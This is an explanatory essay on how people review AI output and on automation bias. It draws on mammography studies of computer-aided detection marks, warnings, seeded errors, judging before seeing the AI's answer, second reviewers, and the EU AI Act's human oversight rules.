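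The analysis leaves those six out. Among the others, people with the one-line label spent 19% longer looking at the page than people with the detailed label, although they had less to read. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label makes readers wonder what the AI did but doesn't explain it. Compared with no label, the one-line label significantly increased viewing time only for lifestyle articles.

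The experiment did not test whether readers caught mistakes, so the extra looking could have been checking or just confusion. In a study by Altay and Gilardi that the paper cites, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said that AI had generated them, whether the headlines were true or false. The label seems to have made people more skeptical overall without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

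Labeling text as AI-generated gives little new information to someone who has just asked a chatbot for a draft. Labels may matter more to later readers, such as a colleague who opens a clinical note a year later and doesn't know that an AI scribe wrote it.

### More marks, and what users hear about them

Developers can make AI miss fewer problems by lowering the threshold for marking one, but users then have more false marks to check. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* (2003) shows how many marks users may have to check. Nineteen radiologists read 120 women's mammograms with and without software. Thirty-one of the women had interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman but marked only 16 of the 31 cancers.

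The marks raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but also raised the share of healthy women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same changes occurred among 1,000 women, seven of whom had cancer, the radiologists would find 0.7 more cancers and make 69 more false recalls, or about 100 false recalls for each additional cancer found. The ratio might be different in real screening, because these cancers were unusually hard to find and the radiologists recalled far more women than they would in a clinic.

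Radiologists may also learn to dismiss marks when many are false. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks they saw. Most of these rejections were presumably right, but someone who dismisses nearly every mark could easily dismiss one that shows a cancer. Newer software can do much better. In the MASAI trial, it raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. Even so, when cancer is rare, lowering the threshold for marking usually adds many more false marks than true ones.

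Changing what users are told about the marks made by computer-aided detection is easier. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. In each experiment, half read that the marks help people find cancers, and the other half read a warning.

The first warning said that using the marks incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer, and it had no detectable effect. The second, much stronger warning said that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often wrong, and that participants should ignore them.

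When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a mark appeared on a healthy breast. They found correctly marked cancers just as often as the other group, perhaps because a red box is hard to ignore even when people are told to.

When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. It also made no detectable difference to how often people found cancers on unmarked images. This is discouraging for screening, where cancer is much rarer still. The comparison may also overstate the warning's benefit, because the other group had read that the marks were accurate and should be used, which may have made that group perform worse. Vendors who advertise only the strengths of their software could do similar harm.

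### Seeded errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so an employer can add some deliberately. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The system then displays a message to the screener that the weapon was a test. An employer could similarly mix drafts with known errors into the AI drafts under review, then remove those drafts afterward.

Seeding also measures how many errors people catch in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, they missed 12%.

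Evans and colleagues added the cases slowly to avoid noticeably raising the cancer rate. To reduce misses, an employer would have to add enough errors to change what reviewers expect. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*), and 7% when half did.

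Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts and makes an error in 1% of them, and each draft takes two minutes to check. If N is the number of real drafts, p their error rate and S the number of seeded drafts, the error rate that reviewers see is

(pN + S) / (N + S)

If reviewers behave like the people in the laboratory, seeding would have these effects:

| Error rate reviewers see | Seeded drafts | Extra checking time | Real errors missed, out of 10 | Extra time for each additional real error caught |
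|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| 10% | 100 | 3.3 hours | 1.6 | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 980 | 32.7 hours | 0.7 | 14.2 hours |

Going from 1% to 10% is worthwhile if an uncaught error wastes more than about 2.4 hours. Going from 10% to 50% would catch only 0.9 more errors and take another 29 hours. These figures leave out the time spent writing the seeded errors and dealing with false alarms, which usually become more common when people expect more errors.

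Short bursts of frequent targets may be more efficient. Kunar and colleagues cite another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers included a set of trials with frequent targets and accurate feedback.

Seeded errors also correct a reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy. The reviewer in an earlier example caught 4 errors in 100 drafts, missed 6, and thought the AI was 96% accurate. If she also caught 40 of 100 seeded errors, she could estimate that the drafts contained about 10 real errors rather than 4.

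Seeded errors help only if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers who practise on spelling mistakes and absurd doses may learn to find those and still overlook a plausible wrong dose. Seeding also creates a new risk, because a seeded error could stay in a patient's record by mistake and cause the harm that seeding is meant to prevent.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Users who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to read mammograms before seeing the software's marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

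Kunar tested this order with 20 people who had no medical training. Each person examined 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start. They judged another 1,000 before seeing any marks, and could then change their answer. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. People missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start and 21% when they judged first, with no significant change in false alarms.

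Judging an image before seeing the software's marks helped people find cancers that lay outside a misplaced mark. It made no detectable difference when the software had marked nothing. When the software was right, people missed 11% of the cancers if they judged first, compared with 6% if they saw the marks at once. They may have been reluctant to change their minds after deciding that an image was clear.

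The best order may therefore depend on how accurate the software is. In this experiment, it correctly marked 60% of the cancers. If people reacted in the same way to better software, the gains and losses from showing the marks at once would balance when it correctly marked between 75% and 85% of cancers. The exact point depends on how the overall averages weight the different kinds of mark. Above that point, showing the marks at once would catch more cancers. Radiologists may react differently from the students in this experiment, who took an average of 1.3 seconds for their first answer and half a second for their second.

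People may also search less carefully the first time if they know marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when they were given no marks at all.

Making the marks optional does not seem to solve the problem. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could ask for the marks after judging an image, but did so only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, though they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

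Asking for a judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so they think before accepting an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

The best-known test with AI is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with about 200 people. Some had to decide before seeing a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations.

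However, participants disliked the obstacles, and the ones that worked best tended to be the most frustrating. People who already enjoy thinking hard benefited most. A hospital might be able to require such a system, but people who can choose their own tools will probably pick one that doesn't make them wait.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if people can work out the answer from the evidence, and even experts' predictions of violence are uncertain. In another study it cites, people were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the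 complete solution.

Judging first also uses up much of the time the AI saves. Nobody would write a whole letter just to check an AI's version of it. A doctor could instead jot down the dose and the most important warning before opening the draft, which would take seconds and help her notice if the draft left either out. The experiments tested full judgements rather than short notes, so the benefit of notes is plausible but not established.

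### A second reviewer with a different task

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram and a further review settles any disagreement. Laboratory studies that Kunar cites support having two readers when cancers are rare. Pairs who searched in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs who worked separately overcame some of the reluctance to report a cancer that readers show when cancers are rare. The drawback is that double reading needs twice as many readers.

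A second reviewer may add more by doing something different. Suppose an AI-written clinical note contains six wrong statements and omits four important facts. One reviewer compares each statement in the note with the recording, and catches 70% of the wrong statements but only 20% of the omissions. A second reviewer could do the same, or could list the important facts in the recording and look for each one in the note. We can assume that this catches 70% of the omissions and 20% of the wrong statements, and that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated:

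| Reviewers | Wrong statements caught, out of 6 | Omissions caught, out of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting from the note | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Two, both starting from the note | 5.5 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Two, one starting from the note and one from the recording | 4.6 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

The advantage would probably be larger in practice, because two people who do the same task tend to miss the same errors.

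The brain scans described earlier give this idea some support, because radiologists looking for one type of lesion found many that a routine read had missed. But those radiologists knew what to look for, and the second reviewer of an AI's output usually doesn't.

A second review can also make the first one worse if each reviewer assumes the other will catch what they miss. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict keeps the second from deferring to it, but the first may still rely on the second to catch errors.

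### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A later law postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

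The evidence does not show that such awareness reliably helps people catch errors. Kunar and Watson came closest to testing this when they warned people how the marks could mislead them. The mild warning had no detectable effect, and the strong one, which also told people to ignore the marks, did not reduce misses when cancers were less common. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when its advice was wrong, and warnings about slanted writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence. The main evidence that a warning can help comes from experiments by Vicente and Matute, but their third experiment shows that it may do little while people are using the AI.

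Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate oversight. A company could teach its staff about automation bias and record their attendance without ever finding out what share of the AI's errors they catch. It could estimate that share by deliberately adding errors to the AI's output and counting how many the staff catch.

The EU AI Act has an extra requirement for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. If both people compare the same two photographs, a close resemblance may fool them both. One could instead check whether the person on the watchlist was somewhere else at the time.
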